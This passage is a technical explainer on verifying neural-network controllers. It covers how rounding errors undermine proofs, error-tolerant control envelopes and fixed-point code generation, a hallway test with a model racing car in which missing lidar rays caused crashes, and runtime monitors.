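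Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve this. Interval arithmetic rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but if the verifier subtracts first, it gets exactly 1 and has nothing to round. If it adds first, it has to enclose 2⁵³ + 1 between the neighbouring floating-point numbers 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both possible results, 0 and 1. The bound is therefore valid for the deployed network if the verifier uses the order that produces the extreme result, but that order is hard to find because even ten numbers can be summed in more than 34 million ways. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help either, because it makes the description of the theoretical network more precise without improving that of the deployed one.

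Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is practically sound when the order of operations can vary. They also show that a dishonest developer who knows the deployment environment can build a network that behaves quite differently there than the verified model does. For an honestly trained network, the differences are usually tiny and matter only where an inequality barely holds.

Counterexamples can depend on rounding too. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that met the conditions to within a small tolerance. Suppose a property requires an output above zero, the true minimum is 0.00005, and the tolerance is 0.0001. One verifier could have proved the property and another "refuted" it, and both answers would have counted as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within its limits, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed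 version of the software. A counterexample that needs the output tolerance still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof. The organisers acknowledge that these rules make borderline cases reproducible but do not settle whether they are violations in exact arithmetic.

### Control proofs with an allowance for errors

A controller must keep the plant safe despite rounding errors. To verify that it does, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) treat rounding as a bounded disturbance. They extend VerSAILLE, a method that transfers a proved control envelope to a neural network, to cover errors in the sensors, computation and actuators.

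Their simplest example is a robot that drives towards a wall. At distance p from the wall, it chooses a speed v and keeps it for one control cycle of length T. The envelope allows any v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p, and in exact arithmetic the robot never hits the wall. But if every command can be off by 0.01 metres per second, a robot that tries to stand still may creep forward. Stopping earlier only delays the crash, because with one-second cycles a robot that stops a metre from the wall can still reach it after 100 cycles.

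No controller within this envelope can be safe, because the robot cannot reverse. A robot that can reverse stays safe by choosing v so that T(v + δ) ≤ p, where δ is the largest possible error. With T = 1 and δ = 0.25, a robot at a distance of p = 0.1 metres must back away at 0.15 metres per second or more. At 0.15, the worst error produces a forward speed of 0.1 metres per second, which takes the robot exactly to the wall.

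The method has three steps:

1. Check the envelope. In every state that the safety proof covers, there must be an action that stays safe under every permitted error. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert express this as a game in which one player chooses the action and an opponent chooses the errors.
2. Check the network. Its own action must remain within the envelope under every permitted error. The error becomes one more bounded variable for the network verifier.
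3. Generate the code. A program called Daisy chooses how many binary digits to use for each number so that the total rounding error stays below the limit in the proof.

Daisy produces fixed-point code, which stores numbers as integers with an implied binary point. Integer addition does not round, so the order of a sum does not affect the result as long as no number overflows its format. Multiplication still rounds, but each rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to achieve practical soundness.

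The first step exposed a flaw in an envelope that Teuber and colleagues had used earlier to verify a neural cruise control. The envelope let a car get so close to the car ahead that only full braking could prevent a crash, and it assumed that the brakes would deliver exactly their nominal force. If the brakes in the earlier example deliver 4.9 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car needs 10.2 metres to stop, so a car with only 10 metres left would crash. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope, proved the new one safe and verified the network again, this time allowing for errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration.

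They also verified a cruise control that chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating, and the two collision-avoidance networks that had passed the original check. When a controller picks from a fixed list of actions, a tiny error can make it choose a different action if two have almost the same score. The proof therefore has to show that both actions are safe wherever an error could switch between them.

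| Network | Proof in exact arithmetic | Proof with errors | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 2 min | 9 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h |
| Collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 19 min | 27 min | 1.7 h |
| Collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 16 min | 19 min | 1.8 h |

The proofs that account for finite-precision errors took at most about five times as long as the original ones, and they still hold for unlimited time. Accounting for finite precision therefore requires little extra verification effort for these networks.

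However, rounding and inaccurate brakes share the same allowance. For the continuous cruise control, Daisy needed 31- and 32-bit numbers to guarantee a rounding error of at most 1.0. The actual error is probably far smaller, because Daisy adds up worst cases over more than 12,000 network parameters. But the guarantee assigns the entire allowance to rounding, which formally leaves none for the brakes. Covering both requires a tighter bound on the rounding error or a proof with a larger allowance.

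### A verified racing car in a real hallway

The cruise-control proofs still assume that the model of the car is exact apart from the permitted errors. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) tested how well a certificate holds on a real vehicle, a one-tenth-scale racing car that had to drive through hallways with right-angled turns. A neural controller chose the steering angle, while the throttle was constant and the top speed was about 2.4 metres per second.

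Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. The only sensor was a lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many rays. The full scan has 1,081 rays and a range of 5 metres, but most of the controllers used only 21 rays. The reward included a penalty for sharp steering outside the turns, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

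The goal was to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall. The car starts somewhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. A verifier called Verisig computed all the positions the car could reach according to the model. To keep the bounds tight, it divided the starting range into pieces of 0.5 centimetres, or smaller ones if the proof failed.

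Ten of the twelve controllers passed. For the other two, Verisig did not finish even with pieces of 0.1 centimetres. An average piece took between one and six hours, only about a tenth of which was for the network. Verisig spent most of the time on the car and the lidar, because a small uncertainty in the car's position can leave open which wall a ray hits, and Verisig has to follow every possibility. It almost finished one small network with 41 rays but finished none with 61.

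Ivanov and colleagues then drove all twelve controllers, including the two without a proof, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten in the original hallway. The table counts the runs in which the car did not hit a wall:

| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Original hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Six trained with TD3, all verified | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
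| Four trained with DDPG, verified | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Two trained with DDPG, not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified controllers crashed in 10 of 100 runs with covered surfaces and in 36 of 100 with uncovered ones. These figures understate the violations, because a car that passed within 0.3 metres of a wall without touching it broke the verified property but counted as safe.

When the hallway resembled the model, the verified controllers were mostly safe, but the two unverified ones did at least as well. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving under those conditions, but the experiment does not show that passing verification made a controller safer. In the original hallway, the training algorithm predicted safety better than verification did. All but one of the TD3 controllers were safe in nine runs out of ten, while two of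 the verified DDPG controllers were safe in two runs or none.

### Missing lidar rays

The crashes came from the lidar. When a laser beam hits a shiny surface, it may bounce away and never return. The sensor then detects nothing, so a wall one metre away seems to be at least five metres away. Apart from such rays, more than 90 per cent of the measured distances were within 5 centimetres of the lidar model's prediction. A few rays failed to return even with the surfaces covered, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to them.

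They reproduced the effect in simulation by removing five rays at random near the turn:

| Verified controller | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe in the original hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units per layer, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units per layer, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

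Testing with a simple fault model thus ranked the controllers in roughly the same order as testing on the track, and took far less effort. The proofs may well have been correct, but they assumed a lidar with no missing rays, and the real lidar had some.

The usual disturbance set, with a small limit on the error of each reading, does not describe this fault. A limit of several metres would include the missing rays, but it would also allow every other reading to be wrong by several metres, and no controller could steer with such inaccurate readings. A more suitable set would allow a few rays to report the maximum distance and require the rest to be accurate. With five missing rays out of 21, there are 20,349 combinations at each of the 70 control steps in a run. A verifier would have to cover them all, while an attack could search for the worst ones. The simulation removed rays at random and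 so measured only the average effect. Removing deliberately chosen rays could be considerably worse.

Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that handled the missing rays. They suggest networks with memory, which could detect that a wall has vanished from one moment to the next.

Later proofs have gone further in other respects. The guarantee for Yang and colleagues' lidar quadrotor, for example, has no time limit, though it also assumes exact readings. For cameras, researchers have replaced the sensor with a generative network that produces an image from the vehicle's position. One benchmark in the 2026 competition joins such a generator to a controller for a taxiing aircraft, with two extra inputs that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof for this combination covers every image the generator can produce within the input limits, but it does not cover glare or dirt on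 the lens if the generator cannot produce them.

### Attacks on the deployed system

An attack on the model cannot reveal where the model differs from the real system. Szász and colleagues point out that the search has to run the deployed implementation to find rounding errors. This does not require a real car or aircraft, because the controller's hardware can steer a simulated plant. To find errors in the plant or sensor model, the attack has to involve the physical system, or at least faults that engineers have recorded on it, such as the missing rays.

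If such an attack breaks the property inside the certified margin, replaying the run in stages can locate the error:

1. Check whether the start and the measured disturbances were within the limits of the certificate. If they were not, as with the missing rays, the disturbance set was too small.
2. Replay the run in the plant model, with the network in very high precision. If the property still fails, the specification or the verifier is wrong.
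3. Replay it with the number format and order of operations of the deployed controller. If the failure appears only now, rounding is the cause.
4. If the run fails only on the physical system, the model of the plant or its sensors is wrong.

The second stage can also begin with a counterexample to the certificate, which is usually easier to find than a failing run. For the planar aircraft, a single state in the slabs at which V rises would have refuted the claimed proof.

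A false proof may go unnoticed even if the attacks find nothing, as the hidden counterexamples show. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Zhou and colleagues note that this approach is tied to particular verifiers and cannot test most others. Such proofs also do not protect against a wrong specification, because the checker would confirm a correct proof of the wrong statement.

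During operation, a runtime monitor checks whether each action is within the proved envelope and can hand control to a backup if it is not. The formulas VerSAILLE uses to check a network originally served this purpose. A monitor catches unsafe commands caused by verifier bugs, rounding or gaps in the checked region. But a monitor that relies on the same lidar as the controller would also register an open hallway where there is a wall. To detect the fault, it needs a second sensor or a comparison between the car's predicted and measured motion.
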